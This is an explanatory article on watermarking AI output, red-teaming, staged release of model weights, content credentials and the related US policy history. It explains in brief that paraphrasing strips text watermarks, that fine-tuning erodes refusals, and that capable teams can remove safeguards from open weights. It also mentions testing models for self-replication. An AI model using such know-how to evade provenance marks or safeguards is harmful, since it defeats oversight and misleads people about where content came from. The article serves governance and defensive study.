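# Watermarking, red-teaming and cautious release of model weights as tools for governing frontier AI

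## What the three tools are meant to prevent

Watermarking, red-teaming and cautious release are meant to reduce the risks of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A watermark is a hidden pattern in the text, images or sound a model produces, which a detector can later find. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model or its safeguards fail, to find the faults before someone exploits them. Cautious release means opening access in steps, with checks between them, and taking special care before publishing the model itself for anyone to download. The three tools have appeared together in AI policy since 2023, but they apply at different stages of a model's development and use, and address different harms.

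### Weights, and who holds them

A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, from writing code to generating images. It is a network of simple processing units, and each connection between two units has a strength, a number that training adjusts when the model makes mistakes. These numbers are the weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, but the resulting model is a set of files. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run or alter it without going back to the developer.

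The weights of a hosted model stay on servers that belong to the developer or a partner, and users send their requests over the internet. The company can therefore watch for abuse, close an account, add a filter or switch the model off. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. People often call such models "open source", but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that most of these releases leave out the training data and the software used for training. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that itself publishes weights, produced the framework jointly, and it discusses the benefits of openness at length. Outside researchers can check a developer's claims, organisations with sensitive data can run the model on their own premises, and people who speak a language that large companies neglect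 can adapt the model to it. However, a company that publishes the weights of a hosted model cannot take them back.

### One model from training to public use

A developer starts by collecting and cleaning huge amounts of text, images or other data. Pre-training on that data takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The developer then refines the model, for instance by rewarding good answers, and trains it to refuse harmful requests. Next, engineers build a product around the model. ChatGPT, as Bengio and colleagues describe it, combines several models with a chat window, web access and software that processes content. Such a product may also have a filter that blocks harmful requests or answers. Refusal training and filters are both safeguards, a general term for anything that stops a model from giving harmful help.

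Red-teaming takes place mainly before a model is released to the public. The name comes from American military war games, in which a "blue team" faced an enemy "red team", and cybersecurity specialists adopted it for simulated break-ins. In AI the term has become less precise, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University that held a workshop on AI testing in December 2024. In a typical exercise, testers learn what the model should not do and then try different ways to make it do that. People often use the same word for capability elicitation, which means testing the most a model can do. Developers need to know both how strong a model's safeguards are and how much dangerous knowledge it has, because a model can have weak safeguards but little such knowledge, or strong safeguards and a great deal of it. Testing also has to continue after release, since each exercise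 tests the model as it is at one moment, and both the product and attackers' methods keep changing.

There are many possible steps between keeping a model private and publishing its weights. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019, and Z.AI did something similar with a much stronger model, GLM-5.3, because its abilities could help attackers as well as defenders. Vetted security partners first examined the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then offered broader access through its own service, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This is Z.AI's own account, given in a framework that its staff helped write, and the order of these steps doesn't show how demanding the evaluations were.

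Watermarking is the last of the three tools to apply, because it happens each time the finished model produces something. On a hosted service, the company controls that step and can mark every output. Someone who runs downloaded weights can leave the marking software out, and Tse and colleagues add that further training or editing of the weights can remove a mark built into the model itself. A company that publishes its weights therefore gives up much of its control over marking. Content credentials, which are signed information about a file's origin attached to the file, also depend on whoever runs the model.

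### The harm that each tool addresses

Watermarks address deception about where content came from. Criminals use AI systems to make material for scams, fraud and blackmail, and to make intimate images of people without their consent. Bengio and colleagues consider it well established that these harms occur, though systematic data on how common and severe they are remain scarce. A watermark can help a platform, journalist or investigator recognise a fake, provided that the generator added a mark and the mark survived, but it does not stop anyone from making one. Watermarks also do little about content that is dangerous because it is accurate, such as a working recipe for a poison.

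Red-teaming is meant to find dangerous help of that sort, such as assistance with weapons or cyberattacks, and dangerous behaviour by the model itself, such as making copies of itself. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices to develop biological weapons. The protection came from the companies' response to the tests. CSET likewise says that red-teaming measures security and does not improve it. An exercise can prove that a weakness exists but can never prove that none does, so a clean result is weaker evidence than it looks.

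Cautious release partly addresses that gap. If someone discovers a serious fault a month after launch, the developer of a hosted model can repair it for all users at once or withdraw the model. If the weights are public, downloaded copies remain in use, a corrected version helps only those who choose to install it, and the developer cannot see who is still using the old one. Cautious release therefore protects the developer's ability to correct mistakes that the tests missed. Theft of the weights would destroy that ability just as publishing them would, so plans for cautious release usually include security against intruders and disloyal staff.

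### Careless users, ordinary misusers and skilled adversaries

All three tools work differently depending on who is using the model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes the research on likely attackers as scattered across policy documents, biosecurity scholarship and intelligence classifications that do not fit together. Tse and colleagues sort the people who might exploit an open-weight model into four groups by skill and resources, from ordinary users with ready-made tools to organisations with resources comparable to a developer's. Three broader groups are enough to show the pattern. Careless users mean no harm. Ordinary misusers do, but they rely on methods that others have published, such as a known jailbreak (an input that gets a model past its safeguards). Skilled adversaries can devise new attacks or change the model.

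A watermark can disappear even when nobody is trying to remove it, which is when one would expect it to work best. Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025), in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, applied Google's text watermark, SynthID-Text, to answers that one of Google's open-weight models gave to five prompts. They then had a different model paraphrase and summarise each answer, as a student or office worker might. The detector found the mark in four of the five originals and in none of the ten rewritten versions. The test was too small to show how often deployed watermarks fail, and the signal was faint from the start. The highest score among the originals was 0.5267, against a cut-off of 0.52.

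People can also damage safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, may erode the model's refusals even when the data are harmless and the person doing it has no bad intent. Red teams do not always anticipate such accidents well, because their members are trying to break the model and most users are not. CSET suggests supplementing their work with a limited release to a small group to see how people actually use the model, which makes staged release a form of testing as well as a restriction.

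The safeguards of hosted models are most likely to work against ordinary misusers. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates twenty mechanisms for governing models in use, including output filters and limits on the number of requests. It rates thirteen as adequate against hostile users of low capability, six against those of medium capability and three against the most capable. These ratings come from a classification scheme, so the exact numbers matter less than the steep decline. Watermarks help against misusers who post a hosted service's output unchanged, but much less against anyone who knows enough to choose a generator that adds no mark.

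Controlling access matters much more when adversaries are skilled. A red team can represent them only if its members are about as skilled, and CSET lists a mismatch between testers and the people they represent as a common weakness. Keeping the weights on a server at least limits an attacker to sending requests. Publishing them exposes the model to all four groups in Tse and colleagues' scheme, with no way to admit some and exclude others.

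It is less clear how much this matters for the very largest models. Tse and colleagues argue that the computing power needed to run and retrain such models concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors, but they also warn that a single capable team can strip out the safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. Those users would still need a large enough machine, or someone willing to host the altered model, so the protection that size provides probably weakens as the price of computing falls.

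### How the tools entered policy

On 21 July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which contains the full text, is most detailed on red-teaming. The companies promised internal and external tests of all major public releases within scope, with attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, self-replication, and bias. They also promised to develop watermarks or other records of origin for audio and visual content, but not for text. The mark had to identify the service or model but not the user.

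The companies promised to protect unreleased model weights from theft. The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), adds that companies should release weights only when they intend to and have considered the security risks. Neither document sets a standard for deciding when publication would be too dangerous. The promises about particular models covered only those more powerful overall than GPT-4 and the other models then available. Eight more companies joined in September 2023 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023), and Apple joined in July 2024.

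President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), issued on 30 October 2023, went further, but further on some tools than on others. It directed the Commerce Department to require developers of potentially dangerous frontier models to report the results of their red-team tests and the measures protecting their weights. Until the department set its own criteria, this requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data were mainly biological sequences. For marking synthetic content, the department only had to survey existing methods and write guidance, and that section of the order did not require private developers to watermark. Biden also ordered a public consultation and a report on open weights, reasoning that publishing them brought both substantial benefits and substantial security risks.

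President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after it was issued (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). In a further order, he directed agencies to suspend, revise or rescind actions taken under the old one that hindered American AI dominance (Federal Register, 2025). The companies' commitments stayed in place because they had never depended on the order. By then the European Union had included a duty to mark AI-generated content in its AI Act.

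*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on whether companies kept their eight commitments. It divides these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores all 16 signatories on what they had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers scored every item independently and agreed on about three-quarters of them, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

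Red-teaming scored 35%, below that average. Seven of the 16 companies had documented internal red-teaming and eight external, but only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that their tests covered all the risks on the White House list. Marking scored 92%, the highest of any commitment, but much of that score comes from companies that make no audio or visual models and so passed automatically. The eight companies that do make them averaged 83.9%, still higher than the score for any other commitment.

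Protection of model weights scored lowest. Wang and colleagues give its average as 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. The difference is due to one company, Palantir, which gets a zero in the introduction and full marks in the results table.

These scores measure what companies disclose. A company that tested its models thoroughly but published nothing would score zero, and companies can have good reasons not to reveal how they guard their weights. The low score for red-teaming may therefore understate how much testing took place. The high score for marking may overstate how well marking works, because the researchers relied on company documents and did not test whether any of the marks could survive ordinary use.

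## How a watermark is put into text and detected

Text offers much less room for unnoticed changes than an image, which contains millions of pixels, many of which software can alter slightly without anyone noticing. The text watermarks that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI now use are in the choice of words rather than in hidden characters, and the marking software has to add them while the model is writing.

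### How a model picks each token

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software then picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Raschka's *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works* puts the vocabulary of current models at about 250,000 tokens, but at most steps only a few of them have any real chance of being chosen. In Raschka's illustration, "Berlin" has a probability of 99.9% after "The capital of Germany is", and 10,000 draws produce it 9,997 times. After "The weather today is cold and", "grey" and "overcast" are about equally likely, and the model picks between them at random.

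Computers usually produce randomness with a formula, called a random number generator, that turns a starting number, the seed, into a sequence that looks random. The same seed always gives the same sequence. Watermarking software computes the seed from a secret key and the few tokens just before the one it is about to choose. Someone who holds the key can therefore recompute the random numbers at every position in a text and check whether the tokens agree with them more often than chance would explain. For the three methods below, this check requires the text, the key and the software that splits text into tokens, but not the user's prompt or the model.

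### The green list

John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published the simplest of the three methods in 2023. At every step, the software combines the key with the preceding token and uses the result to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The split looks random and changes with the preceding token, so a word that is green after "and" may be red after "very". The green list contains a fixed share of the vocabulary, γ (gamma), often one half. The software adds a bonus, δ (delta), to the score of every green token before it computes the probabilities. *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026) describes δ as controlling the strength of the watermark.

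The bonus multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by e<sup>δ</sup>, which is about 7.4 for δ = 2. If "grey" is green, "overcast" is red and the two were equally likely, "grey" now comes up 88% of the time, and the reader loses nothing. The case is harder when "Berlin" has a probability of 99% and half of the remaining 1% belongs to green tokens. The chance of some other token then rises from 1% to about 4% if "Berlin" is red, and falls to about 0.6% if it is green. The average is about 2.3%, more than double the original 1%. The green list therefore changes the distribution the words come from, and a stronger mark changes it more.

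Detection is a matter of counting. If nobody marked the text, about γT of its T tokens should be green by luck. If g tokens are in fact green, the detector computes

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

This is the distance between the actual count and the expected one, measured in standard deviations. Take a text of 200 tokens with γ = 0.5 and 130 green tokens. The expected count is 100, the standard deviation is √50, or 7.07, and z = 30 / 7.07 = 4.24. An unmarked text would score that high about once in 90,000 times. (The formula uses the bell curve as an approximation. An exact binomial calculation gives about once in 75,000.)

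The same share of green tokens is much stronger evidence of a watermark in a longer text. With 65 green tokens out of 100, z is 3 and the chance is about 1 in 740. With 260 out of 400, z is 6 and the chance is about 1 in a billion.

### Aaronson's rule

In 2022 Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, proposed a method that does not change the model's probabilities. The software uses the key and the preceding tokens to compute a number r between 0 and 1 for each candidate token. It then picks the token with the largest r<sup>1/p</sup>, where p is the token's probability.

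Suppose that "grey" has a probability of 0.6 and "overcast" 0.4, and that the key gives them r = 0.5 and r = 0.7. Then "grey" scores 0.5<sup>1/0.6</sup>, or 0.315, and "overcast" scores 0.7<sup>1/0.4</sup>, or 0.410, so "overcast" is chosen. An unsuitable word with a probability of 0.001 would have needed an r above 0.999 to score higher.

This rule reproduces the original probabilities exactly. *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) explains it as a race. Picking the largest r<sup>1/p</sup> is the same as picking the smallest (−ln r)/p, which is the finishing time of a runner with speed p in a lane of length −ln r. When r is uniformly random, the lane lengths follow an exponential distribution, and each runner wins with a probability equal to its share of the total speed. Over all possible keys, "grey" therefore wins 60% of the time and "overcast" 40%.

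To detect the mark, the software recomputes r for each token in the text and adds up −ln(1 − r). In unmarked text, r is unrelated to the choice of words, so each token contributes 1 on average, and 200 tokens have an average total of 200, with a standard deviation of about 14. Marked text scores higher because tokens with a large r are more likely to be chosen. If all 200 tokens came from choices between two equally likely words, the average contribution would be 1.5 and the total about 300, seven standard deviations above the average for unmarked text.

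The rule's weakness is that the key and the preceding tokens fully determine its output. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, note that it tends to give identical answers to identical prompts. Meta's watermark, TextSeal, avoids this by choosing between two keys at random for each token. But the detector has no record of which key was used, so it has to average the scores from both. Sander and colleagues, who developed TextSeal, calculate that this weakens the signal relative to the noise by a factor of √2 when the two keys are equally likely to be chosen.

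The *Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2024 that OpenAI had had a reliable text-watermarking method ready for about a year while staff argued over whether to release it (quoted in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*).

### Tournament sampling

Sumanth Dathathri and colleagues at Google DeepMind published SynthID-Text in *Nature* in 2024, and Google has released it as open source. The method starts with several ordinary random draws from the model's probabilities, so the same token may enter more than once. The key and the preceding tokens then assign each token a list of numbers, for instance zeros and ones. The candidates meet in pairs. In the first round the one with the higher first number goes through, and a coin toss settles a tie. The second round uses the second number, and so on until one token is left. (In practice the software can calculate the outcome without drawing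 all the candidates.)

A tournament of one round shows why the probabilities stay the same. With "grey" at 60% and "overcast" at 40%, two draws give "grey" twice 36% of the time, "overcast" twice 16% of the time, and one of each 48% of the time. If the key assigns "overcast" the higher number, "overcast" wins all the mixed pairs and comes up 64% of the time. If the key assigns "grey" the higher number, "overcast" comes up only 16% of the time. Both cases are equally likely, so "overcast" comes up 40% of the time on average, which is its original probability. Further rounds strengthen the key's influence. The probabilities balance this way only when each match has exactly two candidates. The *Nature* paper also describes larger matches, which distort the probabilities.

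To detect the mark, the software averages the numbers that the key assigns to the tokens in the text. The average is higher in marked text because the watermarking process favors tokens with high numbers.

Aaronson's rule and the two-candidate tournament thus change only the source of the randomness. Specialists call such methods "distortion-free", but the term can mean only that each token keeps its probability, which Sander and colleagues distinguish from preserving the probability of a whole answer. When the same few tokens recur within an answer, as they often do in code and long chains of reasoning, the key produces the same random numbers again, so the choices are no longer independent. The usual fix is to leave the later occurrences unmarked.

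### Why predictable text carries little signal

A watermark can work only where the model has a choice of tokens. Entropy measures this choice in bits, as the sum of −p log<sub>2</sub> p over all candidate tokens, where p is each token's probability. Two equally likely tokens give 1 bit, two tokens with probabilities of 99% and 1% give 0.08 bits, and a certain token gives none. Sander and colleagues prove that no distortion-free watermark can gain more evidence from a token than the entropy the watermark removes from the choice.

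Under Aaronson's rule, a token with probability 1 is chosen whatever its r, so it adds 1 to the score on average, as it would in unmarked text. A choice between two tokens with probabilities of 99% and 1% adds about 1.05 on average, and an even choice between two tokens adds 1.5. Raising the expected score three standard deviations above the unmarked average takes 36 tokens if every choice is even and nearly 3,900 if every choice is split 99% to 1%.

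Real text lies somewhere in between, but it is often predictable. In *HeavyWater and SimplexWater*, Tsur, Long and colleagues (2025) single out code as a hard case because its next token is often nearly certain. They report that even in general, one token has a probability above 0.5 in more than 90% of the distributions that language models produce.

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives everyday examples from the company's Claude models. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" is right, which leaves no choice of words for the watermark to use. When Claude corrects the grammar of an essay, nearly all the words are still the writer's, and the corrections may be too few for the watermark to be detected. A program usually has to be exact, though its comments leave some freedom. A translation by Claude carries the watermark because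 Claude chose every word, even though the ideas are someone else's.

OpenAI's figures for its own watermark, textGrain, show the same pattern. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token passages. OpenAI called the rates for mathematics "substantially lower". These figures are for a false positive rate of 1%, so the detector should wrongly flag one unmarked passage in a hundred.

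Detection rates also vary by language. OpenAI tested 500 prompts on varied subjects in all 24 official EU languages, again at a false positive rate of 1%, and detection ranged from 69.0% in Spanish to 42.2% in Romanian. The company can strengthen the watermark for languages with low detection rates. Since even the Spanish rate was lower than the rate for the psychology passages, 80% is probably too optimistic for ordinary use.

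### Claude's watermark and textGrain

Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text. Anthropic announced it on 14 August 2026 and compares it to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling dice. The moves are just as random, but an observer who knows pi can later recognise the game. The mark contains nothing that identifies a user. In its article, Anthropic doesn't specify how many rounds the tournament has or which detector it uses, and both affect how well the mark can be detected.

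Raschka describes Claude's watermark as a random seed, made from the key and the previous four words, that always leads to the same next word. This simplification fits Aaronson's rule better than it fits the tournament, because SynthID-Text, as Google published it, draws its candidates at random each time. The same prompt and key can therefore produce different answers.

OpenAI announced textGrain on 5 October 2026 in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, which describes text watermarking as an early technology "with significant limitations". OpenAI says it developed its own method to gain more control over the balance between detecting the mark and keeping answers varied. For each word, the software makes several adjusted sets of the model's probabilities, which average out to the originals. The key selects one set, and the model makes a fresh random draw from it. If the originals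 are 60% for "grey" and 40% for "overcast", and there are two sets, one might be 80% and 20% and the other 40% and 60%. A detector with the key can identify which set applied at each position and check whether the text tends to use the words that set made more likely.

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee set out the mathematics from OpenAI's technical report. The software uses the key and the preceding tokens to sort the vocabulary into blocks and fill a table with random numbers, with one row for each block and one column for each adjusted set. It then spreads the model's probability over the table so that each row adds up to the block's original probability and all columns have the same total. Within those limits, it puts as much probability as it can where the random numbers are high, until the key has removed a fixed fraction of the token's entropy. OpenAI can set this fraction, called the "entropy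 budget". A budget of zero leaves the text unmarked, and the two sets in the weather example use up about an eighth of the entropy. The software then uses the key to select a column, and the model draws a block from that column and a token from within the block. The detector adds up scores much as it does for Aaronson's rule.

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee prove that this design makes textGrain harder to detect than Aaronson's rule in long, predictable texts, even unedited ones. Detectability depends on how many tokens in a text are expected to differ from the model's first choice. With the best possible detector, Aaronson's mark stays detectable if that number grows as any positive power of the text's length, while textGrain requires it to grow faster than the square root of the length. They trace this weakness to the limited number of columns in the table and show that a different method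 with the same entropy budget can avoid it.

That theorem describes what happens as texts become very long, so it is of little use for passages of a few hundred tokens. Sander and colleagues tested answers of 200 tokens, with the methods set to give equally varied text and a false positive rate of 0.1%. SynthID-Text and textGrain each reached a detection rate of 89%, and Meta's new TextSeal2 reached 91%, a difference within the margin of error. OpenAI likewise reports that textGrain performs at least as well as SynthID-Text.

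The differences were larger when Sander and colleagues turned on speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model. A small model drafts several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them and replaces those it rejects. The replacements are hard to mark consistently. Detection fell to 50% for SynthID-Text and 67% for textGrain, while TextSeal2, which Meta designed for this situation, stayed at 89%. textGrain reached 84% with OpenAI's own procedure for speculative decoding, but each round of drafting then yielded about 5% fewer tokens. Meta was testing its own product against reconstructions of its rivals' products, and Google and Anthropic may handle the problem differently in their services.

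### Whether marking makes the writing worse

In the largest test of whether watermarking affects quality, Google DeepMind watermarked the answers that some users of its Gemini chatbot received and compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings across nearly 20 million responses. It found no statistically significant difference. In a separate controlled study, people who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality either. Anthropic cites both results and says its internal tests found no effect on content, creativity or readability. OpenAI reports that the watermark changes its Astra model's benchmark scores by no more than they vary between runs, and that earlier tests in ChatGPT showed no change in thumbs-down ratings.

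Many people were unconvinced when Anthropic announced its watermark. Raschka mentions a fear that watermarking makes text worse, and concludes that the mechanism gives no reason to expect this. That seems right for a single answer. The fear makes more sense for the green list, which pushes the model towards words it would otherwise have used less. But none of the watermarks from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta is a green list, so evidence against that method does not apply to them.

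Reduced variety would be a stronger objection than the one critics make. The guarantee that probabilities stay the same holds on average over all possible keys, but a company may use one key for millions of users. Whenever the same few tokens come up, that key biases the choice of the next token in the same way for everyone. If a thousand people ask for the opening of a story, each could get a good one, yet the openings could be more alike than they would be without the watermark. Thumbs ratings and benchmark scores would not reveal this, because they measure answers one at a time. The developers evidently take the problem seriously, since OpenAI designed textGrain to address it and Sander and colleagues make varied answers one of four requirements for a usable watermark. Anthropic's article gives no figures on variety.

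### What a stated false positive rate assumes

Using a single key can also make detection less reliable. The figure of 1 in 90,000 for the green list assumes that each token in an unmarked text is green or red by chance, independently of the others. But human writing is full of common word pairs, and some keys happen to put many of those pairs on the green list. With such a key, the detector keeps finding too many green tokens in human-written text.

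Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, measured how often this happens. They drew 1,000 random keys for each method, ran the detectors on thousands of unmarked passages with the false positive rate set at 1%, and called a key bad if its actual rate was above 1.5%. For both the green list and Aaronson's rule, about one key in ten was bad on ordinary web text and on computer code. The average false positive rate over all keys was still below 1%, so a developer who checked only the average would have missed the bad keys.

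Keys for textGrain and for the simpler of two SynthID-Text detectors did better, with about 5% of them bad on the worst collection of texts. Both methods use the four preceding tokens rather than one, so the same combination comes up less often. (Dao and colleagues had to rebuild textGrain's detector from the technical report because OpenAI has not published it.)

The other SynthID-Text detector uses a trained statistical model, and no formula gives the scores to expect from unmarked text, so its operator has to set the threshold by running it on a sample of unmarked text. When Dao and colleagues used web pages as the sample, the detector worked as intended on similar pages. But on computer code, all 1,000 keys were bad, and the average key flagged more than a third of the unmarked passages. They suspect that this is the version in use but could not confirm it.

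For the methods that have a formula, they recommend a much stricter threshold. To keep false positives within 1%, the detector should flag a text only if its score would occur by chance at most 0.0025% of the time. No key was bad at that threshold. In passages of 1,000 tokens, the detection rate fell only from 99.8% to 99.3% for the green list and from 98.6% to 95.3% for Aaronson's rule, though the loss is greater in shorter passages. The correction requires error rates that hold for any kind of text, so it doesn't work for the trained SynthID-Text detector, whose error rates hold only for text like its sample.

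## How images, audio, video and files are marked

Google calls its image watermark SynthID, like its text watermark, but the software adds it to the finished image by slightly altering the pixels. Because an image is a file, a company can also attach a content credential, the signed record of its origin. Companies increasingly use both, because a credential carries much more information than a watermark but is much easier to lose.

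### A watermark that two networks learn

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel et al., 2025) describes Google DeepMind's image watermarking system, which consists of two neural networks. The encoder takes an image and returns a nearly identical marked copy, and the decoder scores how likely any image is to carry the mark. The networks learn the hidden pattern during training. The encoder marks an image, and software then randomly crops, rotates, compresses or otherwise alters the copy. The decoder has to tell altered marked images from altered unmarked ones, and training adjusts both networks to reduce its mistakes.

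In symbols, training looks for an encoder f and a decoder g that minimise the average of

ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), marked) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), unmarked), subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here x is an image, τ is a random alteration, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer. The first term penalises missed marks and the second penalises false alarms. The visible difference between the original and the marked copy, measured by d, has to stay below ε. Without that limit, the encoder could stamp a logo across the picture. A higher limit makes the mark sturdier but easier to see.

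The watermark can also carry a payload, a string of bits that distinguishes, for example, one model or corporate customer from another. SynthID-O, the version that Google offers to partners, fits 136 bits into a 512-by-512-pixel image. Longer payloads are harder to recover, so there is a trade-off between the payload's length and how robust and invisible the watermark is.

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O on 10,000 photographs with 30 kinds of alteration at random strengths. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it detected 99.98% of the marks, while the best competing method detected 90.62%. With every alteration at its most severe, the figures were 99.72% and 83.37%.

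Some of that gap probably comes from differences in the alterations each method was trained on. StegaStamp, an older method, kept all its marks when the testers added noise but only about a quarter when they changed the image's geometry. Google chose the 30 alterations and trained its own system against a wide range of changes, so the result is good evidence about everyday edits but weak evidence about unanticipated ones.

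Reading the payload is harder than detecting the mark. The decoder read 99.59% of the bits correctly on average, which means about one wrong bit in every two images. A working system therefore has to repeat or otherwise protect the information, and it may detect a mark without being able to identify which model the image came from.

To check whether the mark was invisible, the researchers asked people to look for flaws in 1,000 generated images, with and without the watermark. SynthID-O added fewer visible flaws than any of the other methods. Black-and-white pictures, logos and nearly uniform images are hard to mark invisibly because even small changes show, so a company may decide to leave some of them unmarked.

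Other methods build the mark into the image generator. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content* (Fritz, 2026), a study for the European Commission, describes two. Stable Signature retrains part of the generator so that all its images carry the same signature, and Tree-Ring hides a pattern in the random noise from which the generator starts. Google preferred to add the mark in a separate step because one decoder can then serve all its models, including future ones. This step requires some extra computation and slightly changes every image. Updated decoders must also still recognise old versions of the mark, because Google can't update the images already in circulation.

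Video watermarks often use the same design of encoder, simulated damage and decoder, but they also have to survive the compression that video services apply. For audio, the encoder makes inaudible changes to the sound. The detector needs a long enough clip, and OpenAI gets its best results from clips of 10 to 60 seconds. The encoder can mark audio or video largely while it is being generated, but it can't start on an image until the image is complete. Long recordings may mix marked and unmarked passages, so Google's *SynthID Detector*, a verification portal, can highlight the parts most likely to carry the watermark.

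### What a content credential records

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a non-profit standards body, maintains the usual format for content credentials. Its technical term for a credential is "manifest". According to C2PA (2025), a manifest has three parts: assertions, which are statements about the file; a claim, which ties them to the signer; and a digital signature, which makes later changes detectable.

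Every manifest needs at least two assertions. One lists actions, such as "created" or "edited", and can record that an AI model performed them. The other, called a hard binding, normally contains a hash of the content. A hash is a short number computed from data, and it changes if even one bit of the data changes.

The company signs with a secret private key and includes a certificate in which an outside authority confirms that the matching public key belongs to the company. To check the file, a program recomputes the hash, uses the public key to test the signature, and looks for the signer on C2PA's trust list. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) calls a credential "valid" if it is intact, even if the signer is not on the list, and "trusted" if the signer is also on the list.

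If someone edits the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program writes a new manifest and lists the earlier version as an "ingredient". The file can build up a history this way, which may include the prompt. The signature shows who vouches for this history, but C2PA does not check whether it is true.

Fritz criticises the standard for accepting expired and even revoked certificates. C2PA's explanation only partly answers this criticism. A manifest can contain a trusted time-stamp, which proves that the company signed before its certificate expired, so accepting an expired certificate can be reasonable. But the standard only recommends that a manifest include evidence that nobody had revoked the certificate, and does not require it.

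A credential is easy to lose because it sits in the file alongside the image data. A screenshot copies the pixels into a new file and leaves the old file's manifest behind. Converting a PNG to a JPEG also creates a new file, and software that does not support the standard will usually leave the manifest out. Copying the old manifest across would not help, since its hash would not match the new data. Social networks often resize uploads, and many strip attached information to save space or protect privacy. Fritz notes that manifests often exceed 10 kilobytes and are sometimes larger than the content.

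A program can detect that a manifest has been altered but not that it has been removed, because a stripped file looks the same as one that never had a manifest.

### Fingerprints and logs

Two other methods leave the content unchanged and rely on the company's own records. In fingerprinting, the company computes a compact description of each image, recording or video and stores it in a database. Unlike the hash in a manifest, this description stays nearly the same after small edits. When someone submits a suspicious image, the company computes its fingerprint and searches the database for a close match.

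The database grows with every output, and so does the number of false matches. If two unrelated images match once in a billion comparisons, a search through 100 billion fingerprints would return about 100 false matches. Gowal and colleagues therefore suggest keeping fingerprints only for a limited period. They also propose using the fingerprints to expose forged watermarks. The company would accept an image as its own only if the image has the right payload and matches a stored fingerprint.

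Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Media Integrity and Authentication* that storage costs depend on the medium. A video may need a fingerprint for each frame and another for its soundtrack. Young and colleagues recommend that a person review matches, because these are only approximate. The company may then also have to keep small copies of the images.

Logging means recording each generation, with details such as the time, account, model and prompt. China's rules on synthetic content require providers to keep logs. A log can identify the user, which OpenAI's marks are designed not to do, so logging is the most intrusive of the four methods. But a log is useful only if a file can be matched to the right entry. An exact hash of the output works until the file changes, after which the company needs a fingerprint or an identifier in the watermark.

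| Method | What it can reveal | What it survives | What the company stores | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | The company whose tool processed the content, sometimes the model | Most everyday edits, often including screenshots | The decoder and its keys | Anyone with access to the detector |
| Content credential | The signer, tool, time and history of edits | Exact copying, and edits in software that supports the standard | A signing key | Anyone with compatible software |
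| Fingerprint | A probable match and the details filed with it | Small edits | A fingerprint of every output | The database's owner and those it admits |
| Log | The account, time, prompt and anything else recorded | Any edit, if another method can still find the entry | A record of every request | The company and authorities that can demand it |

A company can combine these methods by keeping a copy of each manifest and putting its identifier in the watermark. If the manifest disappears from the file, the watermark leads to the copy. Young and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, a co-founder of C2PA, examined 60 combinations of results from credentials, watermarks and fingerprints. Only 20 justified high confidence. In each of those, either the attached manifest was valid and matched the image, or the watermark led to a stored manifest whose hash matched.

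The stored copy can therefore fully replace the original manifest only when a platform has removed the manifest without changing the image data. After a screenshot, the watermark may still lead to the right manifest, but the hash no longer matches, so the check cannot rule out that someone altered the picture. Young and colleagues recommend that public tools show only high-confidence results or clearly separate them from the rest.

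### One image from ChatGPT to a verification page

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for a picture of a flooded street. The software has to add the SynthID watermark before it signs the manifest, because if the pixels changed afterwards, the image would no longer match the hash. The downloaded file contains both marks. According to OpenAI's *Content provenance*, a check at this point can return the issuer, model, generation time and the state "trusted" from the credential, and a separate result for the watermark.

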